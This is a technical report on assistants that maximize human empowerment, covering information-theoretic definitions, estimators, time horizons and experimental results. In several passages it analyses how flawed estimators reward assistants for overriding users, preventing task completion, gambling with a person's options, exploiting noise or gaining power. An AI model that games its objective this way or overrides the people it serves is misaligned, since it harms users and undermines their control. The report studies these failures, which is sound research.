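# How estimators, human models and time horizons shape the incentives of assistants that maximize human empowerment

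## What does an empowerment-maximizing assistant maximize?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the future. An empowerment-maximizing assistant is a robot or program that learns to increase the empowerment of the person it helps. The main alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant watches the person, guesses what they want and helps bring it about. The guess can go wrong when people act erratically, change their minds, or want something that isn't among the goals the assistant considers. An empowerment-maximizing assistant instead tries to leave the person able to bring about many different outcomes, and lets them choose one without guessing which they want.

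Most experiments so far use grid worlds and games, but *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the predictable stretches of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer.

### A trapped person and a robot

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) set up a case small enough to work through by hand. A person stands on a grid with blocks on the four neighbouring squares. The person wants to reach another square but cannot move the blocks. A robot can move any block to an adjacent open space. It sees the blocks and the person, but not the destination.

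A robot that guesses a person's destination can put a block on the square the person wants to reach. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the robot no new evidence, so both stay stuck. An empowerment-maximizing robot needs only a measure of how much the person could do from their current position, and it moves blocks to increase that measure.

### From entropy to channel capacity

That number starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

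$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely squares have 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after someone learns $X$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $X$ is the person's action and $Y$ is the square where they end up, it measures how much knowing the action helps predict the square.

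Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any distribution over actions could produce, $C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$. Engineers use it for the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed treating the world as such a line. The agent's actions are the message going in, and what the agent senses some steps later is the message coming out. For a start state $s$ and a window of $T$ steps, empowerment is

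$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

Over a window of one step, the trapped person has five actions: move north, south, east or west, or stay put. With a block on every side, all five end on the same square, so empowerment is 0 bits. If the robot clears three sides, the person can reach four distinguishable squares with certainty, counting the one they stand on. If they chose actions so that each square came up a quarter of the time, the end square would carry 2 bits of uncertainty and knowing the action would remove all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in every deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states.

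Because of the logarithm, the robot gains less from each further option it gives the person. Clearing the first block adds a full bit, the second 0.58, the third 0.42 and the fourth 0.32, so the robot gains most by ending total confinement. Duplicate options add nothing. Du and colleagues describe a robot that controls four doors, one too small for the person and two leading to the same place. Opening all four adds no more to the person's empowerment than opening one of those two and the remaining door.

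Noise can reduce empowerment. Suppose the person lands on one of four squares at random, whatever they do. The uncertainty about the end square is still 2 bits, but knowing the action removes none of it, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Partial noise reduces empowerment without eliminating it. If the person chooses between two exits and reaches the intended one nine times in ten, and the other one otherwise, empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit without noise.

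Two features of the original definition matter for assistants. One is that $S$ stood for the agent's own sensor reading, so influence that the agent could never perceive did not count. A companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of a neuron that a person can make fire without ever noticing the result. Work on assistants usually replaces the sensor reading with the state of the environment, so the designer has to decide which variables belong to the state. That choice can change the empowerment value considerably. In the 2005 grid world, an agent that senses only its own position has a five-step empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere, even beside a box it can push. If the sensor also registers the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because different routes leave the box in different places.

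The other feature is causality. People carry umbrellas on days when the streets get wet, so the two have high mutual information, but carrying umbrellas doesn't make the streets wet. Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment over interventions, in which the action is set from outside and the outcomes that follow are measured.

### Computing the maximum

In a noisy world, counting end states doesn't work, and computing empowerment requires a search for the best distribution over actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from 1972. It starts with a distribution that gives every action some probability, usually the uniform one. For each action, it computes how far the distribution of outcomes is from the average distribution across actions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that divergence, rescales the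 probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until the estimate of capacity stops changing. These updates shift probability from redundant actions to ones with distinctive outcomes.

Suppose the trapped person's north and east sides are open. Under the uniform distribution, the person goes north a fifth of the time, goes east a fifth of the time, and stays in place the other three fifths, because the remaining three actions don't move them. This gives 1.37 bits. One round of the algorithm puts a third of the probability on north, a third on east, and splits the last third among the other three actions. This gives the maximum, $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

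The number of inputs makes the calculation difficult. Over $T$ steps, the algorithm treats every possible sequence of actions as a separate action, so five actions make 3,125 sequences for five steps and almost 9.8 million for ten. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, ran the exact calculation for an agent foraging between two food sources on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment has no Bellman equation, the recursion that lets reinforcement learning build the value of one state from the values of its neighbours, so the algorithm had to start afresh for every combination of position, energy level and belief about the food. They used a five-step window because they judged that ten steps, which would have brought the second food source within range, would take too much computation.

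Empowerment is even harder to compute from rich observations such as camera images, because the algorithm needs the probability of each outcome after each sequence of actions, and nobody can tabulate that for images. Du and colleagues found that existing approximations were also too slow for training alongside a live person, so they instead measured how widely simulated end states spread, which takes less computation. All practical assistants outside small grids make some substitution of this kind. This report calls the substitute an estimator, meaning a procedure that uses samples or a learned network to produce a number that stands in for empowerment.

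### From measure to reward

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an agent that raises its own empowerment. An assistant raises someone else's. Du and colleagues write its reward as

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. The first term covers duties unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight on empowerment. The assistant chooses its own actions, and the person's influence sets the score. The maximization inside $\mathcal{E}$ is only a scoring device. It describes someone who picks actions so as to spread themselves evenly over distinguishable outcomes, and no one expects the person to behave like that.

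The assistant affects the score through the link between the person's actions and their results. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write that link out:

$$p(s'\mid s,a_h) = \sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r)$$

Here $a_h$ is the human's action, $a_r$ is the robot's action, and $\pi_r$ is the robot's policy, which gives the probability of each robot action in each state. The effect of the human's action depends on what the robot tends to do at the time. The robot can therefore raise the score by rearranging the world, such as by moving a block, or by changing how it responds to the human.

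By the second route, a robot that carries the person wherever they point may give them more empowerment than they would have by walking, because the formula counts only whether different actions by the person lead to different results. If the robot instead carries them to a fixed spot whatever they do, their empowerment falls to zero, even if the spot is pleasant. Du and colleagues present their robot as one that clears a path and leaves the walking to the person, but the formula doesn't favor that arrangement.

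What the assistant maximizes also depends on whose actions go into the formula. In a grid world from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a second person starts out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant, which works only for the first person, learns to leave the box where it is.

### What a person could do and what they do

Capacity describes potential, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information computed for the person's actual behaviour instead of maximized over possible behaviours. The reason is largely practical, since the training data come only from the person's current behaviour. (The paper also scores only the person's current action, where Klyubin and colleagues score a whole sequence.) In the earlier example, the person with the north and east sides open has a capacity of 1.58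 bits regardless of habit. If they always walk north, their effective empowerment is zero, because their action was never in doubt and an observer learns nothing from it. If they go north half the time and east half the time, it is 1 bit. Effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity measured over the same actions and outcomes, because capacity is the maximum over all possible behaviours, including the person's real one. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment gets no reward for options the person never uses. This seems sensible when an option is worthless to them, but less so when they might need it in an emergency, as with a fire exit.

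Neither quantity measures whether people get what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes capacity for this and for ignoring people's limited rationality. It proposes measuring goal-attainment power, based on a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals if they pursued it.

Definitions of empowerment also differ in what the person may know while acting. The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the person commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing what happens. In a closed-loop version, each action can respond to what has happened so far. Suppose a room has two doors, only one of which opens, chosen at random, and we count only whether the person ends up inside or outside. A person who must pick a door in advance gets out in half of their attempts, which gives a capacity of 0.32 bits.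 A person who can first see which door opens can leave or stay at will, which gives 1 bit.

Capdepuy worked out the closed-loop case with directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state given everything already observed. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. More recent theory, however, tends to use directed information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it because a person sees the world as they act. Closed-loop empowerment is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, because a plan fixed in advance is a policy that ignores observations.

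### Two horizons under one symbol

The assistant's objective depends on two lengths of time. The influence window, $T$ in the formula for empowerment, is how far ahead empowerment counts the effects of the person's actions. The planning horizon is how far ahead the assistant looks when it adds up the person's future empowerment. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually sets this horizon by multiplying the reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 gives a horizon of roughly ten steps, and a $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives roughly a hundred.

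Suppose a block plugs a corridor six squares from the person, and the robot needs eight moves to clear it. With an influence window of three steps, the block doesn't affect the person's current score, because the person can't get that far in three steps. With a window of ten steps, clearing the block would raise the score immediately. But a robot with a planning horizon of two or three steps gives almost no weight to a gain eight moves away, so it may never start clearing it.

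Du and colleagues set the window and the planning horizon separately, with $T$ and $\gamma$. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses $\gamma$ for both. It draws the future state from a random time whose average distance depends on $\gamma$, and it discounts the sum of influence over the whole interaction by the same $\gamma$, so lengthening one also lengthens the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use "planning horizon" for both the five-step window of their empowerment agent and the hundred-step discount of the agents they compare it with. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a window but no planning horizon, since they score one state at a time. They note that a deployed objective would add up scores over the states the robot's policy visits, and that this could change which policy scores highest.

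### The assistant's own reach

The robot that has just cleared all four sides could put the blocks back. An assistant's reach, as used here, is the range of outcomes it could itself bring about, whether or not it does. The same mathematics can describe reach, with the capacity running from the assistant's actions to later states. Du and colleagues chose not to include a term for reach in their reward. They recount that earlier work on computer-controlled companions in games combined the player's empowerment with the companion's own.

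The robot's reach can affect its reward even when the reward does not measure reach directly. The person's score depends on the robot's policy, so a robot that keeps shoving blocks about at random makes the person's results less predictable and lowers its own reward. An ability the robot never uses does not lower its reward. More reach can also help with the task, since a stronger robot frees the person sooner. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues open their paper with the general worry, known as instrumental convergence, that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives. Increasing someone else's power could well be one of those objectives.

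The assistants that researchers have trained on this objective move blocks, pass dishes around a simulated kitchen and complete code, and they gain little power of their own. One explanation is that the objective restrains them, because an assistant loses reward when it displaces the person's influence. Another is that a short time horizon, a crude model of the person or a noisy estimator may keep the training process from detecting the reward available from gaining power. More accurate approximations should preserve the restraint if the first explanation is right and weaken it if the second is.

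## What does counting reachable states reward?

Du and colleagues needed a score they could compute quickly for the block-moving robot in *AvE*. They simulated the person taking random actions, recorded where each simulated run (a rollout) ended, and rewarded the robot when the end states varied a lot. On the grid, they counted distinct end states. In a spacecraft game, where positions are continuous, they used the variance. Both are count-based estimators, which score a state by the number or spread of end states that rollouts reach. Neither tracks which actions led to which end state, and that omission causes some of the worst distortions.

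### Sampling end states

The counting method comes from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), in which an agent rearranges a small block world loosely inspired by the game Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions per turn and an influence window of 15 turns, giving about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. For each state the agent was considering, the researchers sampled 1,000 random sequences, counted the different locations where it ended up, and took the logarithm of that count.

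The shortcut works only in a deterministic world, where empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. If a sequence of actions reaches a square once, it will reach that square every time, so a single visit proves that the agent can get there at will, no matter how often the random sequences arrive there.

The count is crude, but it produced competent behaviour. In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and walked across, even though it only chose the next action with the highest estimated score. It also avoided dying, although death carried no penalty, because a dead agent's actions all lead to the same state.

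Sampling misses states that random actions seldom reach. If a random sequence has probability $p$ of ending in a particular state, then $m$ samples find that state with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If one random action sequence in a thousand reaches a state, an estimator that samples 1,000 sequences will miss that state 37% of the time. Suppose a person with five actions stands at one end of a straight corridor, ten squares from the far end. Only one of the 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences reaches the far end, so a set of 1,000 samples would include that sequence about once in ten thousand tries.

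Salge and colleagues saw some merit in this bias. Their agent came to prefer states with several routes to each destination, where access is harder to lose, and it reacted more to nearby changes than to distant ones. The bias is less welcome in an assistant, because people walk down corridors deliberately. The robot's score barely changes when it unlocks or locks the door at the far end, but rises far more when it clears the floor around the person's feet.

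The number of samples also caps the score. A thousand rollouts can end in at most a thousand different states, so the estimate can never exceed $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits. If 10,000 end states are equally likely, sampling gives about 9.89 bits, while the true figure is 13.29. If a million are equally likely, sampling gives about 9.97 bits, while the true figure is 19.93. An assistant that cut a person's options from a million to 10,000 would therefore lose 0.07 bits of estimated empowerment, while the person's true empowerment would fall by 6.64 bits. The cap hardly matters on a small grid, but in a more open world it would leave the assistant almost indifferent to removing 99% of the person's options, and a slight gain elsewhere in its reward could be enough to make it remove them.

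### Results on the grid

Du and colleagues tested state counting with a simulated person who always moved towards a goal square, as far as the blocks allowed. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. To estimate empowerment, the robot sampled 1,000 rollouts, assuming that the person could step into any free neighbouring square, and took the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

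For comparison, they built robots that inferred the goal by keeping a probability for each candidate and updating it after every move the person made. One version treated every square as a candidate. Another considered only two candidates, which either included the real goal or left it out. An "oracle" robot knew the goal from the start.

| Robot's method | Corner: success, mean steps | Centre: success, mean steps |
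|---|---|---|
| Counting end states | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the real goal | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the real goal | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Oracle | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look better than it was. Its figure of 2.27 steps in the centre covers only the half of the trials in which the person reached the goal. In the other half, the robot had left a block on the goal. Even so, a robot with a short and correct list of goals was faster than both empowerment robots and never failed.

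The extra steps in the table can be roughly divided into those caused by the objective and those caused by the estimator. Counting should be close to exact on a deterministic grid this small, so the 2.2 extra steps it needed in the centre, compared with the best goal inference, are mostly due to not knowing the goal. Replacing the count with the variance added another 1.9 steps in the centre and 3.6 in the corner. It also led to one failure in 100 trials. Du and colleagues attributed this failure to the inaccurate measure, which could occasionally lead the robot to block the goal, as the goal-inferring robots did.

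### From counting to variance

Counting breaks down when positions are continuous. Two rollouts almost never end at exactly the same point, so 1,000 rollouts would give 1,000 distinct end states nearly everywhere, and every state would get the same score. Du and colleagues used this procedure instead:

1. Start the simulation in the state that needs a score.
2. Take $T$ random actions and record the final state.
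3. Repeat this $N$ times.
4. Put the numbers from all the final states into one list and return its variance.

They assumed that the noise is homogeneous, meaning equally strong in every state, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is high. Variance from independent noise adds to the variance that the actions produce, so homogeneous noise raises every score equally and doesn't change which state scores highest. A high signal-to-noise ratio keeps random disturbances from swamping the effect of the actions in a small sample.

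As evidence for the method, Du and colleagues compared its scores for a pendulum with the pendulum's known empowerment. Both were highest when the pendulum stood upright and comparatively low when it lacked the energy to swing over the top. They left a rigorous study of the method's properties to future work. One reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, thought the procedure differed so much from the original definition that calling it an application of empowerment was a strong claim.

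Variance and empowerment can differ even without noise. Suppose a person on a line can reach position 0 or position 10, each equally often in the rollouts. The variance is 25, and the two options give 1 bit of empowerment. If the person can instead reach every whole-number position from 0 to 9 equally often, the variance falls to 8.25 but empowerment rises to 3.32 bits. A robot that maximizes variance would wall off the middle of the line if that let the person reach one more position at the far end.

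Variance also lacks the logarithm that made exact empowerment most sensitive to total confinement. For $n$ equally likely positions in a row, the variance is $(n^2-1)/12$. Letting a trapped person reach two positions raises the variance by 0.25 and empowerment by one bit. Giving someone who already has ten positions an eleventh raises the variance by 1.75, seven times as much, but empowerment by 0.14 bits.

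The grid results show that a robot helping one trapped person will still free them. But when a plan is risky, the robot may gamble with the person's freedom. For example, a person may have ten guaranteed positions, while a risky plan would give them 20 half the time and leave them stuck on one square the other half. The plan's expected variance is 16.6, about twice the 8.25 for the ten guaranteed positions, so the robot takes the gamble. Exact empowerment averages 2.16 bits for the gamble and is 3.32 bits for the safe option, so a robot maximizing it would leave things as they are.

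Taken literally, the last step of the procedure mixes horizontal and vertical coordinates in a single list and computes the variance of that list. If every rollout ended at the point (0, 10), the list would contain equal numbers of zeros and tens, and its variance would be 25, although the person had no choice. A program that followed the printed steps exactly would reward a robot for moving a person to places where the two coordinates differ.

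### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues then tried the variance method with people. Participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program received the player's input and could replace it with another action when it estimated that the player's choice was sufficiently worse than the best one available. The copilot earned reward for landing at the flags but wasn't given their location, though it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. One version of the copilot also received a bonus for the variance of the lander's final positions over ten random rollouts.

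They first trained copilots with simulated players. One player pressed a wrong button 30% of the time. It landed in 11.6% of episodes alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that received the bonus. Another player repeated its previous action 85% of the time. The bonus made no real difference for that player, with 37.3% success with it and 38.4% without.

In the user study, 20 participants practised alone for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 episodes with the simulated player that repeats itself. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other (standard deviations of 9 and 7 points), a highly significant difference.

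The result is good evidence that the bonus helps novices land, but weaker evidence that the copilot gave them more control. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Based on participants' comments, the copilot seemed to make the lander more stable but reduce their control over the side thrusters, and most players managed to adapt.

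The copilot also had some information about the goal. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that a program with a reward for landing and a memory of the player's inputs could work out roughly where the player was heading. Another reviewer noted that in both the grid and the game, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. Both tests therefore favor any method that counts reachable states.

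The bonus helped only when its weight was small. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. The researchers acknowledged that an assistant relying mainly on empowerment could prevent landing.

The reviewer who had brought up the player's inputs suggested that more rollouts end in the same place close to the landing site, so the variance falls and the copilot does better by staying in the air. The estimator can't be the only cause, though, because exact empowerment would also be low once the lander is on the ground and the game is over, when the player has nothing more to influence. Any assistant that values open options heavily enough has a reason to stop people from finishing tasks.

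The variance bonus does not account for the copilot overriding the player. In the procedure as Du and colleagues wrote it, the random actions go straight to the lander, without the copilot replacing any of them. It therefore measures how widely the lander could move under random control, whoever is steering. If the copilot ignored the player completely, the player's exact empowerment would be zero, but the variance bonus for the same position in the air would not change.

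This estimator therefore removes the restraint that exact empowerment would impose. Du and colleagues remarked that the empowerment of player and copilot is coupled, since both control the same lander. Here a more accurate estimator should penalize the assistant for the control it takes, making it less inclined to take over.

### When noise counts as choice

Suppose a machine beside the person rolls a die every few seconds, and the person can't affect the result. Rollouts end with six different faces showing, so counting gives a score of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits, although the person's true empowerment over the die is 0. A working lamp that the person can switch on or off gives them 1 bit. If a robot maximizing the count-based score could either repair the lamp or start the machine, it would start the machine. It would make the same choice if it used variance, which is 2.92 for the faces of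 the die and 0.25 for a lamp recorded as 0 or 1.

Counting leaves out the term in mutual information that subtracts this kind of noise. To include it, the designer would have to run each action sequence several times and check whether the result changes, which multiplies the number of rollouts.

A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of crossing a street. Someone who uses a pedestrian crossing almost certainly ends up on the other side, whereas someone who jaywalks could end up in many different states, including several in which they are in hospital. The reviewer asked what a robotic wheelchair would do if it tried to empower its occupant by this measure. A wheelchair that maximized variance would have a reason to head into traffic. The published paper concedes that the method is sensitive to noise that varies between states, and the conference's acceptance note lists the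 noise assumptions among the paper's clear limitations.

The robot can also be a source of noise. Shoving blocks around at random lowers its reward under the exact formula. But if the reward is based on counting distinct end states, and the rollouts include the robot's moves, random shoving raises the reward by producing more of those states, even though the person has less control.

### Measures of choice

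Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, also trained assistants to widen what someone else could reach, without telling them the other agent's goal. They call the agent that receives help the leader. They defined three measures of its choice, where $\pi$ is the leader's policy and $n$ is the influence window:

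$$\text{discrete choice} = \left|\{s' : P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid s_t,\pi)>0\}\right|$$

$$\text{entropic choice} = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t,\pi)$$

$$\text{immediate choice} = H(A_t\mid s_t,\pi)$$

Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach, and AvE estimated its logarithm by sampling. Entropic choice is the entropy over those states, so it also depends on how likely each one is. If a leader ends up on one square 91% of the time and on each of nine others 1% of the time, the logarithm of its discrete choice is 3.32 bits, but its entropic choice is only 0.72 bits. Entropic choice can never exceed the logarithm of discrete choice. In a deterministic world, it equals the effective empowerment of the leader's whole action sequence, because the actions determine the state reached. In a noisy world it can be larger, and the die example still scores 2.58 bits.

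Immediate choice covers only one step and uses the next action in place of the next state. It takes very little compute because the assistant needs only the leader's action probabilities and no rollouts. The substitution is valid if every action leads to a different state, but all five of the trapped person's actions leave them on the same square. If they tried all five equally often, their immediate choice would still be $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits.

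Immediate choice also depends on how decided the leader is. A leader who always takes the same route scores 0 bits, while one who hesitates between four directions scores 2 bits. An assistant could raise this score by opening up useful routes, but also by keeping the leader undecided, for instance by making the best route slightly worse so that it no longer stands out.

In practice the measures worked better than these examples might suggest. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their assistants in grid worlds, a foraging task and a game of tag, using windows of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The assistants performed about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. Reward for the leader's choice can give a learning program feedback at every step, whereas reward for reaching a goal may come only at the end.

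In a grid world with a dead end, the assistant's behaviours included blocking the leader's way. A leader in a dead end can reach few states, so an assistant that blocks the way early can keep more states reachable for the leader later. This helps a leader who was about to enter by mistake, but it obstructs one whose goal is at the end of the passage, and counting reachable states more accurately would not make the assistant move.

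## What does a variational estimator reward?

A variational estimator measures the link between each action and its outcome, which counting end states leaves out. It trains a neural network, the decoder, to guess the person's action from the states before and after it. If the guesses are good, the action must have made a difference. The machine that rolls a die beside the person adds nothing to the estimator's score, because its results don't help the decoder guess what the person did.

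### The Barber–Agakov bound

Mutual information is symmetric, so the influence of an action on the next state equals the information that the next state gives about the action:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

Computing the second term, the uncertainty about the action that remains once the outcome is known, requires $p(a\mid s',s)$, the true probability that action $a$ produced the change from $s$ to $s'$. Nobody knows this outside small worlds, so the decoder supplies an approximation, $q(a\mid s',s)$. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives what the substitution costs. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

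$$H(A\mid S',s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. Putting this back into the first equation gives

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

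A divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only lower the total:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \ge H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)\right]$$

Barber and Agakov published this bound in 2003. The gap between the two sides is the decoder's error, so training the decoder to give the true action a higher probability shrinks the gap. Training needs only examples of a state, an action and the state that followed.

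Suppose a person can switch on a red or a green lamp on either the left or the right, and chooses each of these four actions a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about the action is 2 bits. Seeing which lamp is on removes all of it, so the true mutual information is 2 bits. But if the decoder works from black-and-white pictures, it can tell left from right but not red from green, so at best it can give each of two actions a probability of one half. The base-2 logarithm of one half is −1, so the estimator reports 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is 1 bit too low because of the decoder's error.

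A badly calibrated decoder gives a worse estimate. If it always assigned 99% probability to the red lamp on the correct side and 1% to the green lamp on that side, the estimate would fall to −1.33 bits, even though mutual information can't be negative.

### Influence that the decoder can recognize

An assistant can raise this score by giving the person more influence or by making the influence they already have easier to decode. Suppose it can replace the four lamps with three white lamps in different positions. This would lower the person's true influence from 2 bits to 1.58 but raise the estimate from 1 bit to 1.58, so an assistant that maximized the estimate would replace the lamps.

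How easily a decoder can detect a change has no particular connection with how much the change matters to the person. In a picture of a desk, a changed clause in a contract may be nearly invisible while a lamp is obvious, so the assistant would have more reason to help with the lamp. More training can partly correct this, but the assistant also affects which examples the decoder gets. If the decoder does poorly on a rare kind of outcome, the low score gives the assistant less reason to make that outcome available, and the decoder then gets few further examples of it.

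With the right value for $H(A\mid s)$ and enough fresh data, the variational estimate does not exceed the true mutual information on average, so the assistant can't gain from noise as it could when counting end states. But the estimate can fall short by different amounts in different states. Because the assistant chooses by comparing states, it may favor a state where the estimate is more accurate over one where the true mutual information is higher.

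### From an agent's own influence to someone else's

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the bound to estimate empowerment from images. Their agent tried to maximize its own empowerment over a window of five steps. Since empowerment is a maximum over ways of choosing actions, they trained a distribution over action sequences as well as a decoder. For a fixed decoder, the best distribution is

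$$\omega^*(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(a\mid s,s')\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours some sequences over others. A sequence gets more probability when the decoder can identify it from its result. With an accurate decoder, this shifts probability away from redundant sequences, as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does. A poor decoder also shifts probability away from sequences whose results are distinct but hard to recognize. Another network learned to predict the resulting empowerment from the current state, so the agent didn't have to repeat the search each time.

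The method gave good results on problems small enough to check. In rooms with at most 400 states, Mohamed and Rezende compared estimates made from 20-by-20-pixel images with exact values, and the maps of high and low empowerment matched. In a two-room environment the correlation was 1.00, and $R^2$, a measure of fit, was 0.90. This suggests that the estimates ordered the states almost perfectly but were off in scale or level. An agent that moves towards the highest score depends on their order. In larger worlds without exact values, the agent walled off flowing lava and fled a predator.

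A fixed sequence of actions can't respond to surprises. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor and colleagues replaced sequences with options, which are policies that the agent can follow until they end. The agent picks an option $\Omega$ in state $s_0$, follows it to a final state $s_f$, and receives

$$r = \log q(\Omega\mid s_0,s_f) - \log p(\Omega\mid s_0)$$

If the agent picks one of eight equally likely options and the decoder narrows the choice to two, the reward is 2 bits, which corresponds to four distinguishable groups of options. Gregor and colleagues also developed a version with implicit options, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that its reward is biased in random environments and that training can settle on a suboptimal solution.

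These agents measured their own influence, and measuring someone else's changes the method in several ways. An agent can compute $H(A\mid s)$ directly because it knows its own action probabilities, but an assistant has to estimate the person's. If its model is wrong, the average of $-\log_2\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is larger than the true entropy, and the total may no longer be a lower bound. Suppose a person always walks north, but the assistant's model gives each of four directions probability 1/4. The model contributes 2 bits of supposed uncertainty, and the decoder correctly guesses "north" every time, so the estimate is 2 bits even though the person's effective empowerment is 0.

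An agent that favours easily decoded outcomes limits only its own behaviour, but an assistant with the same preference may limit the person's options. The decoder may also respond to differences that the person never notices and miss others that they care about.

Even with a perfect decoder, an assistant can score well without helping the person. Belikov describes two agents that exchange arbitrary messages. If one sends random messages and the other answers each with a predictable reply, the sender's empowerment is high although nothing useful happens. An assistant could raise a person's score in the same way by answering each command with a different beep.

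### An interface trained by mutual information

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) studied people who can act only through an interface, such as someone who controls a robot arm with their eyes. The person sees a state $s$ and gives a command $x$, and the interface turns the command into an action that leads to a new state $s'$. The interface isn't told the person's task and gets no feedback on its actions. Reddy and colleagues trained the interface to increase the mutual information between commands and changes in the environment.

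They first considered $I(X;S'\mid S)$, the influence of the command on the next state, and saw a problem with it. If someone shuffles the letters on a keyboard, each key still types its own character, so the mutual information is the same, but most people would find the keyboard much harder to use. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this result for relabelled goals.) Reddy and colleagues therefore added the information that the state gives about the command:

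$$I(S;X) + I(X;S'\mid S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S,S') = I(X;(S,S'))$$

They assumed that people give more random commands when an interface confuses them. Confusion would then raise $H(X\mid S)$, the uncertainty about the command in a given state, and lower $I(S;X)$. They didn't want to minimize that uncertainty alone, because an interface could do so by frustrating people into giving the same command every time. $I(S;X)$ also includes $H(X)$, which rewards variety in the commands overall.

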